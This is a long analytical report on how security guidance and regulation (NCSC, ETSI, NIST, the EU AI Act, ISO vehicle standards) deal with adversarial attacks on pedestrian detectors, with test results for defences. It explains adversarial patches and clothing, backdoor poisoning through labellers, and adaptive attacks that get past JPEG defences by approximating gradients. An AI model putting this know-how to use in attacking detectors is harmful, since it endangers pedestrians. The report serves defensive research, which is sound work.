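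The advice follows four stages. During design, developers should work out what would happen if an AI component behaved unexpectedly, and choose a model with that in mind. NCSC and CISA list adversarial training among the options to consider. They also recommend limiting the actions that an AI component can trigger and, where necessary, adding fail-safes that don't rely on AI. For the development stage, the advice is mainly to get components from verified sources and to document where the training data came from and how the model might fail.

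Before deployment, developers should protect the model from theft and tampering, and release it only after "appropriate and effective security evaluation". This could include red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. In operation, they should log inputs and watch for changes in behaviour. The agencies suggest looking for adversarial inputs, including images designed to exploit how software crops and resizes them before running a model.

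All of this guidance describes work for developers to do or consider. It sets no level of resistance to adversarial inputs that the finished system must reach, so a company that considers adversarial training and decides against it has followed the guidance.

NCSC gives more detail in its *Machine learning principles*, which are also voluntary. One example is an attack that fools an object detector by making tiny changes to an image. NCSC suggests that simple JPEG compression could sometimes stop it. NCSC also recommends using rules outside the model to catch dubious outputs, and warns developers not to rely on a model to detect its own rising error rate.

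The principles add a fifth stage, retirement, which matters for cars because a scrapped car's computer may still contain the detector. Anyone who extracts it can build white-box attacks against the same model in cars still on the road. NCSC advises particular care in disposing of models that run outside controlled environments.

### From a UK code to a European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) turned the international guidelines into 13 principles with numbered provisions. The code is voluntary, and the government wrote it as the basis for a standard at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). In a 2024 consultation, 80 per cent of respondents endorsed the plan and between 83 and 90 per cent supported each principle. These figures don't measure the code's effect on security.

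ETSI published its version as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and then as a full European standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The current version, 2.1.1, dates from December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Developers have to follow the standard only if a contract or a law requires it.

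Developers who claim to follow the ETSI standard must meet every provision containing "shall", while provisions containing "should" are recommendations. One "shall" provision requires developers and operators to design and build AI systems that withstand adversarial attacks. This is the strongest wording in any of the voluntary documents, but ETSI does not specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a maximum success rate. Probably no current detector could meet the provision if it were taken literally. ETSI also acknowledges that AI systems will remain riskier than other software despite security controls, so the provision presumably requires a reasonable effort, and two assessors could easily disagree about what is reasonable.

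Another provision requires a security assessment, including testing, before release, but again there is no pass mark. ETSI only recommends independent testers.

### NIST's vocabulary of attacks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a taxonomy that gives developers and security specialists common names for attacks. NIST calls it voluntary guidance. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge.

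Hiding, appearing and mislabelling attacks on a finished detector all count as "evasion", a violation of the system's integrity. Latency attacks are "energy-latency" attacks on the system's availability. A backdoor planted through training data is "backdoor poisoning", and tampering with a model before a developer downloads it is "model poisoning" in the supply chain. The term "evasion" does not distinguish a missed pedestrian from a false detection of one, although a car needs different safeguards for each.

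NIST is more candid than the other bodies about defences. It names adversarial training, randomised smoothing (which includes median smoothing) and formal verification as the most promising. Formal verification analyses a network mathematically to prove that no input within a set range can change its output, but it is too slow for large networks. All three reduce accuracy or increase computing time, and NIST says that how to resist evasion while staying accurate is an open problem. It does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application.

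More specific advice may follow. In January 2026, NIST circulated a draft outline of security controls for organisations that use or fine-tune predictive AI, which includes object detectors (NIST, 2026).

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will be binding on the systems it covers. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their makers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. Like the voluntary documents, Article 15 sets no numerical threshold.

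The article tells the European Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. It doesn't mention benchmarks for cybersecurity, although it treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity issue. The Commission could still encourage cybersecurity benchmarks, because the wording also covers "any other relevant performance metrics".

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but shortly before then the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards were late. Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their makers change the design significantly.

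Even in 2028, Article 15 will not apply directly to most of the machines discussed so far. Only a few parts of the Act apply to products in Section B of Annex I, which covers cars and aircraft. EU lawmakers expect the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes the rules for each sector, so Article 15 will affect a car's pedestrian detector only through vehicle rules. The European Parliament and Council also moved machinery, which includes many robots, into Section B, and told the Commission to add matching requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

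### Standards for road vehicles

Carmakers already work with three standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which divide the problem awkwardly. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough, such as a camera that misses pedestrians in low sun. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, although adversarial inputs seem to present a similar hazard.

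ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), which ISO wrote with the engineering body SAE International, covers attackers. It requires manufacturers to identify threats, rate how feasible and harmful each would be, and manage the risks throughout a vehicle's life. Feasibility can depend on the time, skill, knowledge and equipment an attack needs. An attack using a shirt with a ready-made adversarial pattern would rate as easy on most of these. However, the standard does not prescribe specific technical solutions, and an engineer who thinks of cybersecurity as keeping intruders out of the car's electronics could overlook an adversarial poster, which can fool the detector without access to those electronics.

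ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) deals specifically with AI in road vehicles. It covers AI errors that could make a vehicle behave dangerously, which include missing a pedestrian. However, it focuses on safety and leaves deliberate attacks mainly to cybersecurity engineering.

These documents are voluntary, but UN Regulation 155 makes part of the process compulsory. In the EU and other places that apply the regulation, a manufacturer needs an approved system for managing cybersecurity before it can sell a new model, and many manufacturers use ISO/SAE 21434 to show that they have one. An inspector would check how the manufacturer manages risks, but neither the regulation nor the standard sets a limit on how often a patch can fool the detector.

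### One pedestrian detector, stage by stage

Suppose a company is building automatic braking for a small delivery van with a top speed of 25 mph. The van has a camera, a radar and a pedestrian detector.

The team starts with a threat model, a list of possible attackers and what each could make the van do. ETSI requires a threat analysis and recommends that it cover AI-specific attacks "such as data poisoning, model inversion, and membership inference". The last two extract information about the training data. None of the three covers adversarial inputs, such as a patterned shirt worn by a pedestrian, so a team that considered only these examples would miss the most obvious danger to a van. A better list would include printed patterns, lamps aimed at the camera, tampering with training data, and copying of the model by someone who buys a van.

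The team then works out how each attack would affect braking. At 25 mph, hard braking takes about 10 metres, so a patch that works only in the last 4 metres matters less than one that hides a pedestrian who is between 30 and 10 metres away. The team might therefore let the radar trigger the brakes on its own at short range, although this would cause more needless stops.

The company has too few images to train a detector from scratch, so it fine-tunes a public pretrained one. NCSC and CISA advise treating downloaded weights as untrusted code, because opening the file could run hidden instructions. The team scans the file in an isolated environment and compares its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, with the publisher's. A match shows that nobody altered the file after the publisher computed the hash, but the original model could still contain a backdoor.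 ETSI also requires the team to evaluate the model again, though a backdoored detector may pass every test that doesn't include the backdoor's trigger.

NCSC points out that revealing which public model a product is based on helps attackers choose a surrogate. The company loses almost nothing by withholding this information, but someone could still find it out by taking a van apart.

The team collects 10,000 street photographs for fine-tuning. ETSI requires developers to record where public training data came from and how they used it, and recommends noting the web address and date. If somebody later discovers that a collection was poisoned, the team can check whether it used those images and return to an earlier version. The records don't prevent poisoning, and ETSI expects developers to discover it after training, if at all.

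NCSC also suggests dividing the images between labellers to limit any one person's influence. With 20 labellers, each handles 500 images. The *CIS-BA* experiment suggests that about 90 poisoned images could be enough for a backdoor in a collection of this size, though other detectors may need far more. One dishonest labeller could therefore still plant a backdoor if enough of their images contained a suitable trigger. Keeping everyone below 90 images would take at least 113 labellers, so having a second person check each label seems more practical.

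The lack of a threshold matters most in adversarial testing. One team could paste an old patch into ten photographs, while another could hire specialists to design new patches with full knowledge of the detector, then test them on a track. Both could report that they had tested the system as part of a security assessment.

A strict threshold also takes many test runs to check. Suppose the company requires that a patch prevent timely braking in fewer than 1 in 100 approaches. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 299. The team would therefore need 299 consecutive successes to be reasonably confident that the system met the threshold, and the result would apply only to the patches and conditions tested.

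Somebody then has to decide whether to release the van. Suppose the most effective adversarial patch prevents timely braking in 20 per cent of approaches. NCSC and CISA would have the company tell users about the weakness, and ETSI requires developers to pass on threats they can't resolve. But no document states whether 20 per cent is too high. ETSI lets operators weigh the cost of further controls against their own tolerance for risk, even though the person at risk is a pedestrian who never agreed to it. Its standard defines "affected entities" as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems, which seems to exclude a pedestrian in the van's path.

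Once the van is in use, the company has to monitor it. A successful hiding attack leaves no trace in a log of detections, so the team could also save a few seconds of video whenever the radar tracks something the size of a person but the camera system detects nothing. This follows NCSC's advice not to rely on the model to find its own errors. Most of these recordings will probably show signposts and other harmless objects, and the company would have privacy obligations for those that show pedestrians.

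After six months, the company retrains the detector on new images. NCSC advises treating a retrained model as a new one because its behaviour can change in unexpected ways. ETSI recommends new security tests after every "major" update but doesn't define "major". If each round of testing requires another 299 runs, the company has a strong incentive to call its updates minor.

The table shows how each measure could reduce the risk, but not whether it does so in practice. The last column lists what the documents leave developers to decide.

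| Measure | Attacks it could affect | How it could help | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model of the whole vehicle | All | Leads the team to add safeguards outside the detector | Which attackers to consider |
| Secrecy about the base model | Transferred patches and image changes | Makes a good surrogate harder to choose | How much to disclose |
| Less detailed outputs | Attacks built from queries | Hides the scores that guide the attacker's search | Which users see scores |
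| Checks on weights and data | Backdoors | Expose altered files and help trace poisoned images | How thorough the checks are |
| Adversarial training | Hiding, appearing, mislabelling | Makes the model rely less on fragile features | Attack types and perturbation budget |
| JPEG compression | Small changes to the whole image | Removes fine detail that the attack needs | Strength of compression |
| Fail-safe outside the model | Hiding and latency attacks | Radar or a time limit triggers a safe response | What counts as a failure |
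| Red teaming before release | Any attack the testers try | Finds weaknesses while the team can still fix them | Attacks, effort and pass mark |
| Monitoring | Repeated attacks, sensor tampering | Reveals disagreements between sensors | When to raise an alarm |
| Retesting after updates | New backdoors, lost resistance | Catches harmful changes before release | Which updates count |

### General wording or fixed thresholds

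Some legal scholars and computer scientists think the rules are too vague to apply. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte and colleagues identify legal problems and shortcomings in Article 15, and argue that lawyers and machine-learning researchers need to align their terms. Part of the difficulty is that a model's output can change for many reasons, and a promise of "robustness" could refer to any of them. Nolte and colleagues distinguish adversarial from non-adversarial causes, and changes to the input from changes to the training data or the model.

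The EU's experience supports the complaint. When lawmakers postponed the requirements for high-risk AI systems, they acknowledged that the late standards had made compliance harder than expected. Companies would soon be legally bound by the requirements but had no agreed way to show that they met them.

NCSC instead presents its principles as an aid to decisions, not as a checklist or a way to grade systems, so that they can cover many kinds of data, model and use. A limit that makes sense for a van's pedestrian detector would be meaningless for a spam filter. Attack methods also change faster than standards do. If ETSI had required resistance to changes of up to 8 brightness levels, a manufacturer could have met the requirement with a detector that misses anyone holding a poster designed to fool it. Even that limit would be hard to enforce, because researchers measure perturbation budgets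 in different ways.

These are good reasons not to set a single threshold for all AI systems, but weaker reasons not to set one for a particular product. Car-safety programmes already test automatic braking with pedestrian dummies at set speeds. They could dress some dummies in adversarial patterns and publish how often each car stopped in time. Manufacturers might train their detectors to recognise the test patterns, so testers would have to keep changing them. The tests would also not cover attacks that use lamps or backdoors. But buyers and regulators could at least compare cars, which they can't do with certificates that only confirm a security assessment took place.

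## Controlled tests of the recommended defences

NCSC guidance suggests JPEG compression as a defence against small changes to an image, and NCSC also sponsored a test of it. *Uncovering the Vulnerabilities of Object Detection Models* (Carruthers, 2024) reports the test, in which the firm Advai attacked five open-source detectors using COCO photographs. Advai changed each pixel by 1 per cent of its range, or about 2.5 brightness levels. This reduced YOLOv5's accuracy most and DETR's least, with Faster R-CNN in between. Compressing the altered images before detection restored much of the accuracy that YOLOv5 and DETR had lost.

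The ranking is a poor reason to choose DETR. Carruthers warns that results could differ in other uses, and attacks designed for transformers reduced DETR's accuracy to almost zero.

Advai also has a commercial interest because it sells this kind of testing, for example to the unnamed client in Carruthers's *Assuring Computer Vision in the Security Industry* (2023).

### What compression removes

JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and represents each block as a mixture of smooth and fine patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, usually with larger steps for the fine patterns, which people notice less. If the step is 20 and an attacker raises the strength of one pattern from 0 to 8, rounding returns it to 0 and removes the change. If the attacker raises it to 12 instead, rounding takes it to 20 and makes the change larger.

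Stronger JPEG compression uses larger rounding steps, so it removes larger adversarial changes but also more of the picture. HEART's *How To Apply JPEG Compression Defense*, a tutorial for a software library that tests models, illustrates this with DETR on a drone photograph altered by a deliberately heavy attack. At a JPEG quality of 75, DETR found more objects than it had without compression, but only some of them were real. At a quality of 15, where the steps are nearly seven times larger, DETR recovered much of its performance, but the colours of a roof and some trees changed visibly. These results come from one photograph judged by eye. Heavy compression would probably affect the detection of a pedestrian only a few pixels wide more than that of the large objects in a typical test image.

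Advai also ran detectors on compressed and uncompressed versions of each image and treated a large disagreement between the results as a sign of tampering. Discarding the images with the largest disagreements raised the mAP on the rest. This could help a developer clean a set of training images. It is less useful in a moving car, which still has to detect what is in front of it after discarding an image.

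### Attacks that allow for the defence

Carruthers calls compression particularly promising because an attacker can't easily include it in the calculations behind a gradient attack. Compression involves rounding, and a slight change to a pattern's strength usually leaves the rounded value unchanged. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't show the attacker which way to change the input.

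An adaptive attack, one designed with full knowledge of the defence, can replace the rounding with a smooth function that behaves almost the same. Let *v* be a pattern's strength measured in steps and *r* the nearest whole number. One possible replacement is

*r* + (*v* − *r*)³

If *v* is 2.4, true rounding gives 2 and this function gives 2.064. The function's slope there is 3 × 0.4² = 0.48, whereas true rounding has a slope of zero, so the gradient is usable again. In 2017, Richard Shin and Dawn Song used a differentiable approximation of JPEG in an attack and produced images that still fooled a classifier after compression.

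A year later Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used an even simpler method against JPEG. They ran the real compression to get the model's output, but calculated the gradient as if compression had left the image unchanged. This works because a compressed image is very close to the original. Both methods were public years before Advai's test. They were demonstrated on classifiers, but compression happens before the image enters the model, so there is little reason to expect a detector to be safer. Advai's results therefore show that JPEG stops attackers who don't know about it or ignore it.

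The same approximation defeats some much more elaborate ways of cleaning an image. *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026), from the EU-funded GuardAI project, compares "purifiers", generative models that redraw an image to remove any alterations. With three older purifiers, accuracy at classifying faces as smiling or not was about 93 per cent on ordinary photographs and below 4 per cent under an attack that approximated the gradient through the purifier.

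GuardAI's own purifier, VisionGuard, kept 78.4 per cent. Pikoulis and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking, which makes the approximation fail. This makes the score less reassuring, because JPEG also masks gradients until an attacker finds a good approximation. VisionGuard took 7.6 seconds per image on a small computer of the type used in robots, and a reduced version took 3.1 seconds.

Attackers who don't use gradients don't need a substitute. If they can submit images to the complete system, the scores it returns already include the effect of compression, so a trial-and-error search keeps only the changes that still work after compression. Carruthers acknowledges that the defence may work less well in this case.

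Sometimes a defence fails after a much smaller adjustment to the attack. AARD, a detector from 2022, has a component meant to tell attacked images from clean ones. Its developers reported 41.5 AP under an attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 levels in total and moved it by the full 8 in every round. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, kept the limit of 8 but moved pixels by only 2 levels per round. Using AARD's published code and weights, they measured 0.7 AP, compared with 1.3 for a detector with no defence. The component had learned to recognise only large changes, so it missed a series of small ones.

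### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the detector instead of the image. In the notation used for attacks, with *x* for the image, *y* for the correct answer, θ for the weights and *L* for the loss, it looks for the weights that

minimise, over θ, the average over training images of [ maximum over δ of *L*(*x* + δ, θ, *y*) ]

where δ is any change within the perturbation budget. Suppose one set of weights has a loss of 0.2 on an ordinary image and 5 on the worst permitted alteration of it, while another set has losses of 0.5 and 1.2. Ordinary training prefers the first set and adversarial training the second, although the second does worse on the ordinary image.

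Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly, so developers estimate it by running a gradient attack during training. This takes a lot of computation because the attack has to start again whenever the weights change. With a ten-round attack, Li, Chen and Hu needed the equivalent of 20 standard training schedules. They also tried "free" adversarial training, which uses one calculation to get the gradients for both the image and the weights, then updates the two together. It took only two schedules and gave almost the same result, 32.2 AP under attack compared with 32.4.

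#### Starting from a robust backbone

A detector recognises shapes mostly through its backbone, the network that extracts features from the image. Developers usually take a backbone already trained to classify a large collection of photographs, then train the whole detector on a smaller collection. Earlier work used adversarial training only in the second stage. Li, Chen and Hu started with a backbone that had gone through adversarial training in the first stage too, then adjusted it slowly so that it wouldn't lose its resistance.

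The table gives AP on COCO at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The first number in each cell is for ordinary images. The second is for images with changes of up to 4 levels, where the changes were computed over 20 rounds to increase the detector's classification errors.

| Detector | No adversarial training | Adversarial training, ordinary backbone | Adversarial training, robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
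| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 |
| FCOS (one-stage) | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 |
| DN-DETR (transformer) | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 |

The robust backbone improved both numbers for every detector. But even the best versions lost 13 to 14 points on ordinary images, and the attack still cut the remaining score almost in half. Scores were lowest for small objects. On COCO's stricter measure, the three detectors with robust backbones scored only 5.3 to 6.4 on small objects under attack.

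A better backbone helped more than a different type of detector. Replacing Faster R-CNN's backbone with a newer one of similar size raised its scores to 55.4 on ordinary images and 32.4 under attack. Training a robust backbone takes about three or four times as long as ordinary pretraining, but developers can download one of several that other researchers have published. However, Li, Chen and Hu found that attacks transferred more easily between detectors with the same backbone than between detectors with different ones, so a popular robust backbone would help attackers build a surrogate.

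#### Training against patches and clothing

Small changes to the whole image are a poor model of a printed pattern. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, combined the two kinds of change in training. Their method prepares each image in four steps:

1. For each object, decide at random whether to add a patch, with a 50 per cent chance.
2. Place a square at a random position inside the object's box. For a pedestrian 50 pixels wide and 120 high, the square is about 37 pixels wide.
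3. Divide the square into 64 parts and keep the 32 where the gradient is largest, since changes there do the most damage. Pixels in those parts can change by up to 64 levels.
4. Add a faint change of up to 4 levels to the whole image.

They then attacked the finished Faster R-CNN directly, with full access to its weights. This counts as an adaptive attack because adversarial training adds no separate component for an attacker to get around. The table gives AP for people. The first column uses photographs, and the second uses photographs with the 2019 hand-held patch pasted in. The last two use computer-generated people wearing adversarial clothing.

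| Training | No attack | 2019 patch | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Robust backbone, whole-image changes | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

These gains are large, particularly against adversarial clothing, which PBCAT never used in training. They seem to depend on the combination, since a detector trained on square patches alone scored 35.4 against the 2019 patch, slightly worse than one with no adversarial training, and no more than 1.6 against either kind of clothing.

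The loss on ordinary photographs is only 0.8 points, but the test set is easy. The method in the middle row lost 0.3 points on these photographs, but it lowered Faster R-CNN's score by 12.9 points on COCO, which has 80 classes and many small objects. A developer who tested only on the easy photographs would badly underestimate how much the method can lower detection performance.

Results also varied between detectors. PBCAT raised DN-DETR's score against the 2019 patch from 2.4 to 56.3, but it raised FCOS's only from 53.9 to 58.0. Training FCOS on whole-image changes alone reduced its score against the same patch to 29.9, so a defence against one kind of attack can make another kind more effective. Li, Zhu and colleagues did not test YOLO models, because nobody had published robust backbones for them. A company that uses YOLO would have to train one first.

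Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for the whole-image method. PBCAT does not slow the finished detector, which is a considerable advantage over defences that add processing to every image. There is little evidence from physical tests. In four videos of people in adversarial clothing, the PBCAT detector found the wearers in most frames.

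#### Mixing attacks

PBCAT combines two shapes of change, but a developer can also combine attacks with different aims. Winter and colleagues took a YOLOv3 pretrained on COCO and trained it further on altered PASCAL VOC images. They used OSFD, which aims only to make the output wrong, and EBAD, which changes labels. EBAD's budget here was 50 levels, enough to distort the image visibly. The table gives mAP.

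| Further training on | No attack | OSFD | EBAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| Ordinary images | 75.8 | 8.3 | 28.1 |
| OSFD images | 73.5 | 69.1 | 53.5 |
| EBAD images | 68.7 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 68.9 | 64.8 |

The mixture nearly matched the best result in each column but lost 2.8 points on ordinary images. Keeping some unaltered images in the training set did not help much. In a test with a third attack, CAA, cutting the share of altered images from 100 to 25 per cent regained about 2 points on ordinary images but lowered the score against OSFD from 53.0 to 23.0.

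These scores look far better than those of Li, Chen and Hu, but the tests differ in an important way. Winter and colleagues prepared the training images once, from the original detector, whereas adversarial training, as formulated, requires a new worst case every time the weights change. They also seem to have tested the retrained detectors on attacks built against the original one. If so, the results show that a detector can learn to resist attacks built against its earlier version, which is useful against an attacker who has only an old copy. They don't show what would happen if someone ran OSFD against the retrained model.

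Computing time may explain the choice. OSFD takes 44 seconds per image and EBAD 17, so preparing a 75:25 mixture of about 5,000 images takes roughly 52 hours on one graphics card. Repeating that for each of the 50 passes through the training set would take more than three months.

### Finding and removing patches

Many defences leave the detector unchanged and try to find the patch and blank it out or paint over it. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Junhao Zheng and colleagues compared nine of these and two certified defences. They used 94 patches from 13 attack methods, built with full knowledge of 11 detectors but not of the defences. The table gives AP for people under hiding attacks, first as the average over all detectors and then as the lowest result for any combination of attack and detector.

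| Defence | What it looks for | Mean AP | Lowest AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | Areas unlike ordinary image data | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | Areas that don't belong in the scene | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | Patterns learned from known patches | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | Abrupt changes in texture | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| AdYOLO | Patterns learned from known patches | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | Patterns learned from known patches | 60.9 | 20.6 |
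| Jedi | Areas with unusually high information content | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | Unusually strong responses inside the network | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | Areas unlike ordinary image data | 56.2 | 12.0 |

The three leading defences had almost equal average results, but NutNet had clearly the best worst-case result. It was also among the faster defences. PAD took about 30 seconds per image, long enough for a car at 50 kilometres an hour to travel more than 400 metres.

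NAPGuard located patches most precisely, but attackers succeeded least often against NutNet, whose precision was only average. When Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 printed patches from 3 to 9 metres away, PAD lost its lead because it often mistook people for patches and removed them. This in effect hid the pedestrians from the detector, as an attacker would want. The defences as a group did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera.

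Removing a patch also can't restore what the patch covered. When Pikoulis and colleagues pasted unoptimised plain grey squares, 64 pixels wide, over objects in aerial photographs, YOLOv5's AP fell from 0.993 to 0.165. A defence that replaced an adversarial patch with plain grey would leave the detector with the same problem. Painting in a plausible background helps with larger objects. The GuardAI project's SaliSAM does this without training and corrected the output for 37 to 89 per cent of attacked images, depending on the photographs and the type of patch. It also introduced errors in 1 to 2.4 per cent of unattacked images.

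#### Patches that look natural

The defences improved detectors' scores much less against natural-looking patches, such as pictures of dogs, than against other patches. SAC raised average precision (AP) from 33.9 to 52.4 for the 2019 patch but made no difference for GNAP, a patch designed with an image generator. DIFFender lowered AP for GNAP by 6 points.

The gains were small partly because these patches were weak to begin with. Detectors with no defence scored 73.5 against GNAP and 71.2 against DM-NAP, a similar patch, so there was little to recover. With PAD, they scored 83.2 and 84.6, compared with 68.4 against the 2019 patch. Natural-looking patches are harder for a defence to find, but in this test the garish 2019 patch still hid an attacker better.

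Researchers had suggested that natural-looking patches evade defences because they contain less of the fine, sharp detail that defences detect. Zheng and colleagues measured this detail and found little difference. They argue instead that the defences were trained on too narrow a range of patches. Retraining three of them on the benchmark's larger collection raised AP by about 15 points on average, which supports this explanation. SAC's score against AdvCloak, a pattern absent from the new training set, rose from 4.2 to 71.3. AdYOLO's rose only from 18.3 to 22.4, so training on a wider range of patches doesn't reliably make a defence effective against new ones.

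#### Patches designed to avoid removal

An attacker who knows that a defence detects abrupt texture can make a smoother patch. Zheng and colleagues found that this weakened LGS, and that SAC was also easy to bypass. Zmask and Jedi were more robust, because a patch without the properties they detect also has less effect on the object detector.

PAD was the most resistant of the patch-finding methods. It uses a large general-purpose model to segment the image, and attackers have trouble calculating useful gradients through that model. DIFFender's randomness protects it in a similar way. As with JPEG, this protection may last only until somebody finds a good way to approximate the gradients.

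The tests by Li, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the ranking of defences depends heavily on the attacker. In the benchmark, where patches made no allowance for the defence, NAPGuard raised Faster R-CNN's average from 46.4 to 85.8. When Li, Zhu and colleagues built the 2019 patch against the detector and NAPGuard together, the score was 47.0 with NAPGuard and 37.3 with no defence. With LGS it was 24.1, worse than with no defence. Jedi did best of the ten defences that don't rely on adversarial training, at 64.4, but none of the ten scored above 6 against adversarial clothing. The two studies used different patches and photographs, so the attacker's knowledge of the defence doesn't account for the whole difference, but it is still the most likely reason NAPGuard's gain shrank from 39 points to 10.

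### Certified defences in the same test

Zheng and colleagues tested the two certified defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, on images containing one or two copies of the T-SEA patch. The table shows AP for people under each defence and, for comparison, under two of the best patch-removal methods.

| Defence | YOLOv3, one patch | YOLOv3, two patches | Faster R-CNN, one patch | Faster R-CNN, two patches |
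|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 29.8 | 43.7 | 41.0 |
| DetectorGuard | 68.5 | 68.3 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.2 | 68.9 | 71.5 | 71.0 |
| PAD | 86.6 | 80.2 | 84.7 | 81.3 |
| NutNet | 87.4 | 84.0 | 86.1 | 83.6 |

The uncertified methods scored 10 to 19 points higher than the certified ones. All of these figures measure performance against one known attack, and none is a guaranteed minimum. ObjectSeeker can guarantee detection for some of the test objects, but NutNet offers no guarantee, and its score of 87.4 could fall substantially against a patch designed to defeat it.

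DetectorGuard's score is harder to interpret because there is no natural way to count its alerts in AP. The score of 68.5 might understate the defence's value for a car that slows down at every alert, or overstate it if false alerts were frequent.

When a second patch was added, ObjectSeeker lost less than half a point, while PAD lost between 3 and 6. However, the computation ObjectSeeker needs multiplies with each extra patch, and the benchmark includes no results for either certified defence against three patches.

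## Studies of whether development practices reduce vulnerability

Tests of single defences show how much a measure can help when applied to a detector. The effect of guidance also depends on how many teams adopt the measure as a result. Suppose a training method cuts an attack's success rate from 80 to 40 per cent, and new guidance raises the share of teams using the method from 10 to 30 per cent. The average success rate across all teams would fall only from 76 to 68 per cent.

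Researchers could so far include few cars in a direct comparison of detectors built with and without the guidance, because most of the guidance dates from 2023 or later and carmakers usually take several years to develop a car model. They have much more data on ordinary software, because many programs and the records of their flaws are public.

### Two studies of open-source packages with opposite results

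Most software includes packages, which are pieces of free code that programmers download from public collections such as npm (for the JavaScript language) and PyPI (for Python). Scorecard, an automated tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, checks how carefully a package's developers work. It gives 0 to 10 points on each of up to 18 checks, such as whether a second person reviews each change, and combines them into an overall score.

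Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, compared these scores with the number of reported vulnerabilities in 2,422 packages. Each extra point was associated with about 0.5 more vulnerabilities, although the researchers had expected fewer. The score explained only 4 per cent of the variation in vulnerability counts between packages, so it was a poor predictor.

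The choice of packages may have produced this result. Zahan and colleagues had scores for almost 960,000 packages but used only those with at least one reported vulnerability, about one in 400. Leaving out the rest can reverse a comparison. For example, if ten of 1,000 carefully developed packages had three reported vulnerabilities each, and 100 of 1,000 carelessly developed packages had two each, the first group would have 30 vulnerabilities and the second 200. But among the affected packages alone, the first group would average three and the second two.

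Popularity may also have affected the results. The packages averaged 72 million downloads a year, and widely used code attracts more people looking for flaws. Zahan and colleagues acknowledged that they had not adjusted for this.

Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, repeated the comparison with different data and got the opposite result.

| | 2022 study | 2025 study |
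|---|---|---|
| Packages | 2,422 from npm and PyPI | 146,951 from npm |
| Packages with no known vulnerability | Left out | Included |
| Vulnerabilities counted | All ever reported in the package | Those still open, including in other packages it uses |
| Adjusted for | Nothing | Age, size, contributions, downloads, number of dependencies |
| Higher scores went with | More vulnerabilities | Fewer vulnerabilities |

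Zahan and Williams used propensity score matching to adjust for differences between packages. They first estimated each package's probability of scoring above the median, based on the five traits in the table. They then paired each high-scoring package with a low-scoring one that had almost the same probability, and compared the outcomes. The paired packages should be alike in the measured traits, so those traits can't explain a difference in outcomes.

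After matching, packages with higher scores had fewer open vulnerabilities and updated their dependencies (the other packages they use) sooner. But they took longer to replace a dependency with a known vulnerability once a fixed version was available. The estimated difference was 74.7, apparently in days, compared with an average delay of about 1,085 days. The longer delay appeared in smaller, older projects with few contributors. In larger and newer projects, packages with higher scores replaced vulnerable dependencies sooner. Zahan and Williams suggest that security practices may burden small teams with extra work. They had data on these delays for only 15 per cent of the packages.

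The size of the benefit is uncertain. The regression gave a coefficient of −1.4 for each point of the score, which Zahan and Williams read as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities. However, this type of model uses a logarithmic scale, on which −1.4 would normally mean a 75 per cent fall in the expected number (e^(−1.4) ≈ 0.25). The matched estimate for open vulnerabilities was −1.9, but the paper doesn't make its units clear.

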